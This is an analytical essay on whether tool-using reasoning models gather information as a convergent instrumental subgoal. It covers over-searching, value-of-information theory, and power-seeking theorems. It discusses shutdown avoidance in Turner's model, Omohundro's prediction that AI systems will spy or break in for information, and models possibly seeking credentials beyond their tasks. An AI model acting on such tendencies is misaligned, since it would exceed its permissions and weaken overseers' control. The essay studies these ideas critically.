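# Information acquisition as a convergent instrumental subgoal in tool-using reasoning models

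## How reasoning models gather information while they answer

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out a long chain of thought before its final answer. On its own, it can draw only on the text in front of it and what it learned in training. The leading systems of late 2026 add a search engine, a program that opens web pages, and an interpreter that runs code. With these tools, the model can collect information while it answers, and it often collects more than the question needs. This might be mere waste, but it might also be a small, everyday example of theorists' prediction that very different agents will pursue the same few useful things whatever their goals are.

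Reasoning models gather information through tool calls, which are structured requests they send to outside programs while they answer. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (Zeng, You and colleagues, 2026) reduces a tool call to the name of a function and its arguments, so a search is little more than the name of the search tool and a query. When the model has written a complete request, software outside the model pauses the writing, runs the search and adds the results to the model's context (the text it can read as it continues). The model then resumes its answer.

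### One answer, step by step

A transcript in *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows the whole loop on a small scale. The model had seven billion parameters and was trained to search a 2018 copy of Wikipedia while it reasoned. In one test question, it had to find the city and state where a singer was born, given only that the singer was behind a women's fragrance called Curious.

The model begins by restating what it has to find. It could then name a singer from memory and answer at once. A related model that the researchers had trained without search did this, assuming the singer was Beyoncé and answering Houston. The searching model instead writes a query about the fragrance and retrieves a passage that names Britney Spears.

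The model reasons again and faces the same choice with more information. It sends a second query, for Spears's birthplace, and retrieves a passage that gives it as McComb, Mississippi.

That is the full answer, with both city and state. But the model reasons that, since Spears was born in McComb, Mississippi, it needs to find out which city and state that is, so it sends a third query for the town's location. The query returns a passage with the county and the 2010 population. The model then stops searching and answers correctly.

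Jin and colleagues agree that two searches were enough, and they interpret the third as self-verification to firm up the conclusion. This seems charitable, because the model expresses no doubt about the earlier results just before the third query. It treats the city and state as still missing, in a sentence that contains both, and uses the word "confirm" only after the search. Checking and confusion would both produce the same query here, and the transcript alone doesn't show which it was.

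The same model doesn't always search for too long. Asked whose death, dramatized in a play, helped end the death penalty in Australia, it searched once, found Ronald Ryan and answered. But on a question about a film with the actors Steve Cochran and Ray Teal, it sent the same query twice in a row and got the same passage both times. It then searched for the director Sam Peckinpah and wrongly gave his name as the answer.

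Developers could avoid all these choices by running one search on the user's question and giving the model the results at the start, as many earlier systems did. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026) explain that this fails when an answer depends on several linked facts, because the second query has to name something that only the first passage supplies. For example, a model has to find out that a question is about Britney Spears before it can look up her birthplace. Across seven sets of questions, Jin and colleagues' searching model gave exactly the expected answer 43% of the time on average, compared with 30% for an off-the-shelf model with one search up front and 28% for a model trained to reason without search. Searching while answering is therefore usually useful, but it is hard for the model to know when to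 stop.

In this system, the loop ended when the model wrote an answer or reached a limit on the number of actions. Its instructions allowed any number of searches within that limit. A request for one line of text had therefore become a series of steps, and what the model wrote after each finding determined whether it continued.

### From a quick lookup to deep research

Current commercial systems run the same loop with far stronger models. OpenAI tells developers that its reasoning model GPT-6.2 Astra can choose whether to search and can refine its searches as it reads the results. Reasoning models can run a search, open a page or look for something within a page. In an earlier version of the same documentation, OpenAI described the searches as part of the chain of thought and said that the model analyses the results, then decides whether to keep searching.

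Anthropic similarly lets its Claude models decide whether to search. According to its developer page *Web search tool*, a question about a single fact typically takes one to three searches, and research that compares several things can take ten or more. Developers can cap the number. The stated policy is that Claude searches for information that is recent or likely to change, and answers directly when the request draws on established facts. In the page's sample response, however, Claude searches for the birth date of Claude Shannon, an established fact, since he was born in 1916. The sample is meant to illustrate a data format, so it is weak evidence of how Claude behaves, but it is a fair example of the kind of search at issue.

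Extra searches add more tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write) than they first appear to. In the survey *Toward Efficient Agents*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out that the output of each step becomes part of the input to the next. Suppose that every search returns *r* tokens, and that each result stays in the input at every later step. Over a turn with *n* searches, the model's inputs then include a total of about *r* × *n*(*n* + 1)/2 tokens of search results, or 6*r* for three searches and 55*r* for ten. Newer versions of Anthropic's tool let Claude write code that filters the results before they reach the context. This reduces *r*, but the total still grows roughly with the square of *n*.

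A deep research system applies the loop to questions too broad for a quick lookup. *EMBERS* (2026), a paper on testing such systems, defines them by planning over many steps, repeated web search and the synthesis of evidence. It also distinguishes systems that follow a single loop of reasoning and acting from those that divide the work among several agents, typically a planner, some researchers and a writer. The *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026) compares the deep research systems of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, each of which has its own tools and budgets.

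According to OpenAI's *Deep research in ChatGPT*, the user describes the result they want, ChatGPT proposes a research plan that they can edit, and the user later receives a structured document with citations. Producing such a document can take a very large number of searches. In *DR Tulu 2*, Chen, Faria and colleagues train a small open research agent and say that a single attempt at a training question often takes hundreds of searches.

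### How training shapes the loop

The model in the perfume example learned to search through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), without being given a rule for when to stop. Jayadas and colleagues consider RLVR central to most recent progress on reasoning benchmarks.

In training, the model attempts a question with a known answer several times. It picks its words partly at random, so it may search twice in one attempt, five times in another, and not at all in a third. A simple program scores each final answer by comparing it with the known one. Training then adjusts the model's weights to make the text in the better attempts more likely and the text in the worse ones less likely.

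"Better" here means better than the other attempts at the same question. Jayadas and colleagues, who trained a small search model with five attempts per question, use a quantity called the advantage:

advantage = (reward of this attempt − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

If two of the five attempts are right and score 1 while the other three score 0, the average is 0.4 and the standard deviation is about 0.49, so each right attempt has an advantage of about +1.2 and each wrong one about −0.8. If all five attempts earn the same score, there is no difference to learn from, and the question contributes almost nothing. Both research groups leave the retrieved passages out of this calculation, so training strengthens or weakens only what the model wrote itself, including its search queries.

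Both groups also use an outcome-only reward, which depends on whether the final answer is correct and ignores how the model reached it. Suppose one of the two correct attempts made two searches and the other made six. Both get +1.2, so training reinforces the four extra searches along with everything else in the longer attempt. But searching more also has a risk, because an attempt that runs out of room before it answers scores zero. It would take experiments to determine which effect is stronger. The large developers may also use other rewards, so recipes for small open models are only a rough guide to how Claude or GPT learned to search.

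The automatic check can also reject correct answers. Jin and colleagues required an exact match with the reference answer. Asked for the title of the first album by the rock band Weezer, the model found the right passage in one search and answered "Weezer". The album is self-titled, but the reference answer was its nickname, "The Blue Album", and the researchers list the case as a failure.

### Goals, subgoals and the extra search

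Two terms from the theory of goal-directed agents are useful for asking what the extra searches are for. An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake, and an instrumental subgoal only because it helps with something else. For example, a woman who wants to be at her sister's wedding looks up the train times. Being at the wedding can be treated as her final goal, and finding out the times is an instrumental subgoal, which she drops if a friend offers her a lift.

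Instrumental convergence is the thesis that certain subgoals help with a wide range of final goals, so many different agents are likely to pursue them. For example, a wedding guest, a job applicant and a burglar might all look up the same train to get where they are going.

Acquiring information is an obvious candidate for such a subgoal, since most plans go better with an accurate picture of the world. In the perfume example, the final goal might be a correct answer, which would make the first two searches instrumental subgoals. But it is an open question whether a trained model has goals in this sense or only habits that training rewarded.

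The perfume transcript leaves three questions open. One is whether models really do gather more than they need. A single redundant query is weak evidence, since a careful person sometimes looks a thing up twice. The clearest cases are those in which no search could help. Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, study what they call over-searching, the use of a search tool when it doesn't improve the answer. In their opening example, a user asks who will be president of the United States in 2075. A model without search replies that no one knows, while the model with search starts working out what to look up.

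Zeng and colleagues propose two reasons why models might over-search: models misjudge what they already know, and rewards that count only the final answer encourage needless tool calls. Neither requires the model to pursue information as a goal. The query about McComb's location could have come from a fixed habit of searching before answering, a failure to notice that the answer was already there, or the pursuit of certainty as a means to a good score. These explanations look the same in a single transcript, but they predict different behaviour elsewhere, for instance when searching takes more resources, or when the model has good evidence that its answer is already right.

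The remaining question is whether the tendency extends beyond information. The loop works the same way for any tool, so the kind of structured request that runs a search can also open a private file, use a password or start another machine. Deep research in ChatGPT already has access to connected services such as Google Drive, though OpenAI makes that access read-only and keeps the providers' own permissions in force. Over-searching may well stay limited to search engines if it is a narrow habit that models learned with them, but if it comes from a general tendency to secure whatever might help, the same models should also seek permissions, credentials and computing power that their tasks don't require.

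## When a piece of information is worth getting

Calling a search unnecessary requires a standard for when a search is worth making. Decision theory provides one based on what the agent could expect before searching, regardless of what the search finds. A traveller who checks the departure board and finds the same platform as before hasn't necessarily wasted the check, because the platform might have changed.

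The value of a piece of information is the expected utility of the best choice an agent can make after learning it, minus the expected utility of the best choice it can make without it. Utility measures how good an outcome is for the agent, and expected utility is its average over the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. In *Agent Incentives* (2021), Everitt, Carey and colleagues credit Howard with first defining the idea in the 1966 paper "Information Value Theory". Howard's definition measures the value of information in the same units as the decision itself, so an agent can compare it with the cost of getting the information. *ToolGate* (2026), a paper on models that work with images, applies this comparison to tool calls and says an agent should seek outside evidence only when the expected gain in performance exceeds the cost.

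### A bet on a horse

Ahmed and Salow's *Don't Look Now* uses the example of a bet on the racehorse Red Rum, which pays $1 if he wins and loses $1 if he doesn't. If a bettor thinks Red Rum has a 40% chance of winning, betting has an expected value of $0.40 − $0.60 = −$0.20, so the best choice is not to bet, which is worth $0.

Suppose a tipster offers a forecast, and the bettor thinks it is equally likely to be a win or a loss. If the tipster forecasts a win, the bettor would put Red Rum's chance at 70%, so the bet would be worth 0.7 − 0.3 = $0.40. If the tipster forecasts a loss, the bettor would put the chance at 10% and stay out, which is worth $0. Listening first is therefore worth 0.5 × $0.40 + 0.5 × $0 = $0.20. The best choice without the tip was worth $0, so the value of the information is $0.20, and the bettor should pay no more than that for it.

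A weaker tip might move the chance to 48% or 32%. It is still evidence, but it is worth nothing because the bettor would not bet in either case. A tipster who is never wrong would let the bettor bet only when Red Rum is going to win. That is worth 0.4 × $1 = $0.40, which is the most any information about the race can be worth.

The third search in the perfume example, about McComb, seems to have been worth little. It had some value if there was a real chance that it would expose a mistake about the birthplace, but none if it could only return the town's county and population, since neither could change the answer.

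### Good's theorem

None of these tips leaves the bettor worse off in expectation. In a three-page note from 1967, "On the Principle of Total Evidence", the statistician I. J. Good proved that free evidence never leaves an ideal agent worse off in expectation. Torsell (2024) explains in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* that Good was answering a puzzle from the philosopher A. J. Ayer. A horse has one probability of winning given its rider, and another given its rider and many other facts. If both are correct relative to their evidence, why should a bettor prefer the second?

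Good's answer compares two ways of choosing. Here *a* is an option, *e* is a possible finding, P(*e*) is the probability of that finding, and EU(*a* | *e*) is the option's expected utility given that finding.

choosing now = max over *a* of [ Σ P(*e*) × EU(*a* | *e*) ]

looking first = Σ P(*e*) × [ max over *a* of EU(*a* | *e*) ]

An agent who looks before choosing can pick the best option for each possible finding, while an agent who chooses now must settle on one option for all of them. Since the agent who looks first can still pick that same option every time, looking first can't have a lower expected utility, and it has a higher one unless a single option is best whatever the finding. Ahmed and Salow compare this to a government that can set a different tax regime in each state, which will do at least as well by its own measure as it would with one regime for the whole country.

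The argument is older than Good's note. Torsell traces versions of it to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey, a 1931 paper by Janina Hosiasson, and Leonard Savage's 1954 book on statistics.

Good's proof has several assumptions:

- Looking is free, in money, time and lost opportunities. As Ahmed and Salow stress, Good doesn't recommend observing everything before doing anything.
- The agent updates correctly. After learning *e*, it gives each hypothesis the probability that it previously gave that hypothesis conditional on *e*, and it then picks the option with the highest expected utility.
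- Looking doesn't itself change how well any option turns out.

Even then, the guarantee covers only the average, and an honest tip can still lose the bettor money on the day.

Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* describes a simple case in which the last assumption fails. A reader prefers a crime novel to a biography because of the suspense. A plot summary would reveal the villain, and the reader would then prefer the biography. The summary is free and accurate, but the reader is better off without it.

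Ahmed and Salow describe a case in which the agent can't tell exactly what it has learned. An unmarked clock has one hand with 60 possible positions, and a glance shows the position only to within one step either way. A bettor can pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the position is an odd number, or 60 cents for one that pays $1 if it is even. Without looking, the bettor gives each a 50% chance, so neither ticket is worth buying. If the hand is at 53, a glance narrows the position to 52, 53 or 54. Two of the three are even, so the bettor buys the even ticket and loses. A bettor who glances loses in the same way at every other position.

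The possible findings in this case overlap, but Good's proof requires them to be separate. If the bettor knew that the glance had narrowed the hand's position to exactly 52 to 54, they could infer that it was at 53. Philosophers disagree about whether evidence is ever like this, but the case shows that the rule "look first if it's free" also depends on how the possible findings relate to one another.

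### The price of a tool call

Tool calls take time and tokens, so the theorem alone doesn't justify them. Zeng and colleagues derive a condition that includes the cost. They give an attempt a reward for a correct answer and subtract a charge for the resources it used. The best policy is then to call the tool only if

P(correct | tool) − P(correct | memory) > (λ / R) × (C_tool − C_memory)

P(correct | tool) is the probability that the model's final answer is right if it calls the tool, and P(correct | memory) is the probability if it answers from memory. R is the reward for a correct answer. C_tool and C_memory are the resources used by the tool call and by answering from memory, measured in seconds, tokens or calls. λ (lambda) is the penalty per unit of resources. The right-hand side is therefore the extra penalty for calling the tool, as a fraction of the reward for a correct answer.

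Suppose a model is right 95% of the time from memory, 97% with one search, and 97.2% with two. Let R be 1 and let C count searches, so that λ is the penalty per search.

| Searches | Chance of a correct answer | Gain from the last search | Price at which that search stops paying |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 95.0% | – | – |
| 1 | 97.0% | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| 2 | 97.2% | 0.002 | 0.002 |

If a correct answer is worth $1, the first search is worth up to 2 cents and the second up to 0.2 cents. If each search costs 0.5 cents, the model should search once and stop.

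An outcome-only reward has no penalty for searching, so the right-hand side of the condition is zero and any search with a positive gain is worth making. That includes both searches, and would include a third that added only a hundredth of a percentage point. Zeng and colleagues call the result rational overuse. A search that is optimal under this reward can still be wasteful for a user who waits for the answer and pays for the tokens.

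The result for calls without a penalty describes the best policy for a given reward, which training may not find. It also covers only calls that improve the odds. A call that adds nothing leaves the expected reward unchanged, so the lack of a penalty doesn't by itself explain why a model makes a query that couldn't have helped. Researchers can subtract a penalty from the reward for each call during training. The same trade-off applies to further reasoning without tools, since each extra paragraph uses tokens and may not change the answer.

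Applying the condition to one call at a time can also give the wrong result when calls are useful only in combination. Suppose a model must name the city where the singer behind a perfume was born. It doesn't know who she is and has a 10% chance of guessing the city. A search that supplies only her name might leave the chance at 10%, while a second search for her birthplace raises it to 90%. If each search carries a penalty of 0.1, the first fails the condition on its own, but the two together gain 0.8 for a total penalty of 0.2. The model should therefore compare whole plans, which is much harder when a research task may need hundreds of searches.

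*To Call or Not to Call* (Wu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) divides the decision to call a tool into need, utility and affordability. Need is whether the model falls short without the tool, utility is how much the tool changes the result, and affordability is whether that change justifies the cost. Need limits utility, since a tool can't add more than the model lacks. If a model is 95% accurate from memory, searching can add at most 5 points, so if a correct answer is worth 1, no search that costs more than 0.05 is worth making. If a user has a fixed number of calls for many questions, the best plan is to use them where the gains are largest.

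Need is also easier to estimate than utility because it depends only on the model and the question. Utility depends on what the tool will return and how well the model will use it. Wu and colleagues trained small classifiers on the internal activations of six open models to predict need and utility. The classifiers for need usually beat the models' own judgment, but those for utility brought only small and inconsistent gains.

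### When a search makes the answer worse

An ideal agent could ignore a useless passage, so a free search would never lower its expected score. Real models often can't ignore useless passages, so their gain from searching can be negative. Measuring that gain takes care because, as *ToolGate* points out, a single run shows the outcome with the tool call or without it, but not both.

Wu and colleagues therefore ran every question both with and without search. In one task, models described 500 entities taken from real chat logs, and a second model scored how factual each description was. The average score of GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, rose from 0.61 without search to 0.76 with it. Taking the better of the two results for each entity would have given 0.81, so search added 0.20 to the average through the descriptions it improved and took away 0.05 through those it made worse. Of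 the 150 descriptions that scored in the top band without search, 32% dropped to a lower band with it. These descriptions could not have moved up a band, so some of the drops may be ordinary variation.

Zeng and colleagues found a similar pattern with code. They gave Gemini 3 a Python interpreter and a set of school mathematics problems. On problems it had usually solved without tools, its accuracy fell from 98.0% to 86.5%, while on the harder ones it rose from 11.9% to 62.9%. They attribute the fall to extra text in the context that added no information and disturbed the model's reasoning. That is plausible, but their comparison doesn't separate the effect of context length from other possible causes, such as badly written code.

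The content of the extra text can matter more than its length. In *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested models on 144 questions whose answers change over days or weeks. GPT-5.4 got 48.6% right without search and 70.1% with its built-in search, but it did substantially worse with third-party search tools than with its own, so the value of a search depends on the tool as well as the question. Leading models often retrieved all the evidence they needed but were then misled by pages that conflicted with it, so finding the evidence wasn't the main difficulty.

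Hu and colleagues tested which kinds of page mislead a model by giving the smaller GPT-5.4-mini fixed sets of documents that always included the evidence it needed. It got 70.8% right when it saw only that evidence. Adding outdated pages reduced this to 64.6%, and mixing in pages that answered a slightly different question reduced it to 55.6%. Accuracy was 43.1% with fabricated pages and old pages under new dates, and hiding the web addresses lowered that to 34.0%. In the version with outdated pages, neither their number nor the position of the right document significantly affected accuracy.

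Misplaced trust in sources was part of the problem. When the researchers swapped the web addresses of true and false documents but left the text unchanged, accuracy fell by 23.6 points. Judging a page by its source is usually sensible, but here the models gave the source more weight than the content. GPT-5.4-mini's accuracy recovered from 43.1% to 57.6% when a reasoning model first filtered the documents for relevance and reliability, so models can judge evidence better than they do by default.

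These results don't contradict Good's guarantee, which holds on average over the findings an agent could expect. Hu and colleagues chose many of their documents to mislead, but two people who checked 30 of the questions found none in which the misleading documents kept them from identifying the right answer. The models had enough information to answer correctly but used it badly, which violates Good's assumption of correct updating.

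Search can also hurt when the right response is to decline to answer. In tests by Xie and colleagues, search raised accuracy on answerable questions by an average of 24.0% but reduced correct refusals on unanswerable ones by 12.8%. Noisy search results also led the models to search more. Searching again after a bad result can be worthwhile if the next result is likely to be better, but it won't help when the question has no answer.

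A model also has to decide whether to search before it sees the results, so it acts on its estimate of the gain. Zeng and colleagues argue that models underestimate what they know and overestimate their tools. Suppose the model that is right 95% of the time from memory thinks it has an 80% chance of being right, and assumes that search always gives the right answer. It would estimate a gain of 20 points when the real gain is 2, and would search at any penalty below 0.20, ten times what the search is worth. A well-calibrated model that searches only because searching carries no penalty would stop once the penalty passed 0.02.

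### A test that needs no numbers

All these calculations require probabilities that are hard to obtain. Everitt and colleagues give a test that uses only a causal diagram. The diagram has a node for the decision, one or more nodes for utility, and a node for each other relevant variable, with arrows from causes to effects. An arrow from a variable to the decision means the agent observes that variable before it chooses.

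The test applies to any variable X that the decision doesn't affect:

1. Add an arrow from X to the decision, as if the agent could observe X.
2. Treat the decision and everything else that the agent observes as known.
3. Look for an open path between X and a utility that the decision affects.

Knowing B closes a path in which A causes B and B causes C (A → B → C), or in which B causes both A and C (A ← B → C). But when A and C both cause B (A → B ← C), the path is closed until the agent knows B or something that B causes. Two variables with no open path between them are called d-separated.

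Observing X has no value without an open path, whatever the probabilities. Everitt and colleagues proved that when there is an open path, observing X has positive value for at least some probabilities and utilities that fit the diagram, so no better test is possible from the diagram alone.

In the paper's example, a university uses a model to predict applicants' grades and wants the predictions to be accurate. In the diagram, race affects which high school a student attends, the school affects the student's education, and education affects the grade. The high school is therefore worth observing, but gender isn't, because it affects none of these. Race isn't worth observing either if the high school is one of the model's inputs, because race affects the grade only through the school. If the university removes the high school from the inputs, race becomes worth observing.

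In the perfume example, the decision is which city to name, and the utility depends on whether Spears was born there. McComb's population has no path to her birthplace, so the test rules it out. A second biography of Spears passes because the first might be wrong and both depend on where she was really born, which leaves an open path between the second biography and the right answer. The same is true of a third biography or a tenth. With fallible sources, almost any relevant search passes, so the test can't be used to decide when to stop. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that it can't compare the strength of incentives, so that decision has to depend on how much another search would gain and the resources it would use.

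Their version also covers only a single decision, while a model that searches and then answers makes at least two. *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* (2022) extends the test to soluble diagrams with several decisions. Roughly, a diagram is soluble if the best decisions can be found one at a time, starting from the last. The method removes useless observations repeatedly, because removing one can make another useless. It does not cover agents that remember their own earlier decisions.

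An earlier paper in this line of work, *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019), calls a positive result an observation incentive. The incentive depends on the objective and the situation. If the university rewarded its model only for speed, for example, no fact about the applicants would be worth observing. A trained model may still ignore useful information or keep looking at information that doesn't help.

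## Whether information is a subgoal that most goals share

Whether a fact is worth knowing depends on what an agent wants, so two agents in the same situation can have reason to look up different things. Instrumental convergence requires something more general: agents with very different final goals must nearly all have reason to gather information of some kind. The argument for this has four steps:

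1. Most goals depend on facts that the agent doesn't know.
2. Learning those facts improves the agent's choices.
3. Capable agents notice this.
4. Most capable agents will therefore seek information.

Even very odd goals depend on facts the agent doesn't yet know. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Nick Bostrom (2012) imagines one agent that wants only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay and another that wants only to calculate digits of pi. The sand counter has to find out where the beaches are. The pi calculator can do its calculations without outside facts, but it would do better if it knew how reliable its hardware was and where to get more of it.

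Good's theorem supports the claim that learning improves choices, but only for an agent that gets the information free and updates on it correctly. Bostrom expects more intelligent agents to be more likely to recognise what would help them. Training can also lead a model to seek information without recognising why it helps, because reinforcement learning strengthens searching if attempts with a search score better than attempts without one.

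The argument that most goals share information as a subgoal leaves open how much information a capable agent will seek. Its conclusion fits both a wedding guest who looks up one train and a guest who reads every timetable in the country.

### Where Omohundro and Bostrom put information

The convergence argument goes back to *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), in which the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that are present unless something explicitly counteracts them. The abstract lists drives for a system to model and improve itself, to clarify and protect its goals, to protect itself from harm, and to acquire resources and use them efficiently, but it doesn't list a drive to acquire information. In a 2008 talk on the paper, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro named the basic resources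 as space, time, free energy and matter. The drive closest to seeking information is self-modelling, since a system that plans to rewrite its own software has to understand it first.

Omohundro mentioned information explicitly a few years later, in *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013). Its main example is a robot whose only goal is to win chess games. The robot would benefit from more computing power, and also from money, which it could spend on information in the form of chess books and tutors. Omohundro then adds, in a single sentence about resource acquisition, that systems will want to get information by trading, spying, breaking in or building better sensors.

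Bostrom's paper contains the standard statement of the thesis. Bostrom argues that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue some of the same instrumental values, because these would raise the chances of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. He discusses five: self-preservation, keeping one's final goals intact, cognitive enhancement, better technology and resource acquisition. He covers information under cognitive enhancement, writing that better reasoning improves decisions and that agents will value many kinds of information for similar reasons.

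Neither author gives information its own heading, and they put it under different ones. Bostrom's reason for seeking information applies only when the information improves a decision. He notes in a footnote that a fact that will never affect any of an agent's decisions has no value to it. Treating information as a resource like energy would suggest a broader claim, that more is nearly always better.

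Philosophers dispute some of the other subgoals on Bostrom's list. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, for example, argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. That objection doesn't affect the argument that information helps agents make better decisions, but it is a reason to judge each proposed subgoal separately.

### The sea squirt

Bostrom qualifies the claim that most goals share information as a subgoal. An agent with access to reliable expert advice may need little knowledge of its own. Knowledge takes time and effort to acquire and must be stored and processed, so an agent may prefer less of it. An agent might also value ignorance of certain facts for its own sake, or because it helps the agent keep a commitment or make a good impression.

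Bostrom's example of an agent that is better off with less capacity to process information is the sea squirt. The larva swims about until it finds a suitable rock and attaches itself permanently. It then has little need for complex information processing, so it digests part of its own brain. The larva needed information only while it still had to choose where to settle.

Bostrom also objects to Omohundro's word "drive", because it suggests an urge that the agent has to resist. Filing a tax return is a useful step towards many human goals, but nobody would normally say that people have a drive to do it. Once people have filed a return, they have no reason to file the same one again. Likewise, an agent that gathers information only because it helps with something else should stop when more information no longer helps.

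Bostrom expects an agent to place a very high value on cognitive enhancement in one situation, when its goals are fairly unbounded and it could become the first superintelligence and shape the future as it prefers. Small improvements in its decisions would then have enormous consequences. A model looking up a singer's birthplace is in a very different situation.

### Options and rewards in Turner's theorems

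Omohundro and Bostrom argued for the thesis in prose, and Alexander Turner and colleagues later tried to prove a version of it in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). The philosopher David Thorstad describes their model in detail in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). In this model, an agent moves between a finite number of states, and a reward function assigns a reward to each state. The agent follows the plan with the highest total reward, with later rewards counting for less.

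The main result is that "most" reward functions favour choices that keep more options open. Suppose one door leads to shutdown, where the agent stays for good, and another leads to a corridor with two rooms, either of which the agent can stay in. There are six ways to assign rewards of 3, 2 and 1 to shutdown and the two rooms. In four of them, the 3 goes to one of the rooms, so an agent patient enough to ignore the time in the corridor prefers the corridor. Turner and colleagues proved a general version of this. If one choice leads to a set of options that contains a copy of what another choice offers, the choice with more options is optimal for at least as many rearrangements of the rewards as the other. Since shutdown leads to a single state, most rearrangements favour avoiding it.

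The paper defines power as an agent's ability to achieve a range of goals from where it is. In slightly simplified notation, Thorstad gives the formula as

power(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average over R of [ best(s, R) − R(s) ]

Here s is the current state, R is a possible reward function, and best(s, R) is the total reward from the best plan that starts at s. The discount rate γ (gamma) is the fraction of a reward's value that remains after each step of delay. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for the current state, because power should reflect only what the agent can still influence. The fraction at the front keeps the total finite as γ approaches 1.

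The formula finds the best plan for each reward function before taking the average, so it treats the agent as already knowing where the reward is, with nothing to look up. Suppose that one of two rooms contains a reward of 1, the other contains nothing, and each room is equally likely to have the reward. The best plan is worth 1 in either case, so the average is 1, ignoring the discount. An agent that had to pick a room without knowing which one had the reward could expect only 0.5. The difference of 0.5 is the value of finding out, which the formula already includes in its average.

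To cover information gathering, the model would need states that the agent can't tell apart, plans that depend on what it observes, and a search action that changes what it knows. Part of the result would probably still hold, because a free search leaves every earlier plan available, as in Good's proof. But if searching takes a step, it delays every later reward by one step, and the options after searching may no longer include all those available without it, so the theorem would not determine in general whether the agent should search.

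Thorstad also objects that counting possible goals doesn't show which ones a model is likely to have. Most rearrangements of a person's values would favour some crime against an old lady, such as robbery, blackmail or murder, over helping her across the street, since there are many more ways to harm her than to help. It doesn't follow that a decent person was lucky to avoid such values, because upbringing doesn't pick values at random. Training doesn't pick a model's tendencies at random either. Even if most possible reward functions favoured heavy searching, that would be little evidence of how a model trained on one particular reward would behave.

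Thorstad also shows how easily the count changes. Developers could replace the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, which he calls Dreamland, that the agent can move around in but never leave. If the network is large enough, the theorem implies that most rearrangements favour entering it. Thorstad thinks that a sophisticated agent would see that the states were all much alike and give little weight to their number. The same applies to information. A million copies of one web page offer a million things to read, but an agent that has read one has little reason to open another.

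Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, also studies agents with randomly selected desires, and finds that instrumental rationality biases them towards choices that leave less to chance. Looking something up before acting often leaves less to chance, so this result may be closer to information gathering than Turner's. But the finding is modest, and an agent with this bias could still decide that a particular search wasn't worth the time.

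### A universe made of bits

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) models resources directly. Its universe is divided into regions, and the agent cares about the final state of only some of them. The agent can use resources from one region to act in another. The paper defines a "cheap lunch" as a series of actions, such as building solar panels, that may need resources to start with but doesn't permanently use any up and produces new ones. Suppose a cheap lunch in a region the agent is indifferent to would let it do better elsewhere than it could without that region's resources. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that every optimal strategy then takes resources from that region.

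They illustrate this with a toy universe in which each region is a row of bits. The agent wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. It can destroy any bit by burning it to gain a unit of energy, and it can use a unit of energy to flip a bit. The agent burns essentially everything in the regions it doesn't care about.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that their model treats the agent, which can see every bit, as "more or less omniscient". They suggest that a version for agents with limited abilities might reveal more convergent subgoals, including acquiring information about logical truths that are hard to compute.

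A small change to the toy universe shows what such a version might look like. Suppose the agent can't see one of the bits it cares about, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and has one unit of energy that it has no use for except to flip that bit. Whether it flips the bit blindly or leaves it alone, it ends up with a 1 half the time. If it looks first, it flips the bit only when it is a 0, and always ends up with a 1. Looking once therefore raises the expected number of 1s by one half, and looking again adds nothing.

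If the hidden bit is instead in a region the agent doesn't care about, the agent can burn it for one unit of energy whether it is a 0 or a 1, so it gains nothing by looking. The energy helps with whatever the agent wants to do elsewhere, but knowing the bit's value is useful only to an agent whose goal depends on it. Energy is therefore a better candidate for a universal subgoal than any particular piece of information.

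The model would also need to let the agent's later actions depend on what it finds in a search. At present, the agent settles on its whole sequence of actions in advance, which makes sense if it already knows what will happen. The definition of a resource is broad enough to include techniques, so it could also cover knowledge that makes certain actions possible, such as a password, but it wouldn't cover a search with an uncertain result.

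### Useful, pursued, or pursued at any price

Thorstad's main complaint about the convergence thesis is that it runs together claims of very different strength. He separates them as follows:

- Goal Realization: certain things would raise the chances of success for a wide range of goals.
- Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue those things.
- Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: they are likely to pursue them to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

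Thorstad points out that money would help with many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. An agent with several goals may decide not to pursue something useful if doing so conflicts with some of them. An agent that does pursue money may want no more than a monthly salary.

Goal Realization is very plausible for information in general. Nearly all goals benefit from some fact or other, though few benefit from a specific fact such as the population of McComb, Mississippi. The meaning of "raise the chances" still needs to be settled. Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it is to promote a goal. A search that turns up a convincing but false page makes success less likely, even if the agent was right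 to expect the search to help. The claim is safest if it concerns what the agent can expect before it searches.

Goal Pursuit seems easier to defend for information than for power. The scruples that keep Thorstad from robbing banks don't apply to an ordinary web search, which takes nothing from anyone. But they do apply to some ways of getting information. Someone curious about a colleague's salary can look up typical pay for the job without being tempted to open the colleague's post. So it is reasonable to expect capable agents to make ordinary searches, but that doesn't establish that they will also spy and break in, as Omohundro predicts.

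The catastrophic claim is hard even to formulate for information alone, because an agent's knowledge doesn't disempower anyone until the agent acts on it or takes over other people's machines to collect more. An agent that makes thirty pointless searches, or reads a private file without permission, has gone well beyond what its task needs without threatening humanity. Thorstad is interested in existential risk and has no reason to distinguish among these intermediate cases, but most questions about current reasoning models concern them.

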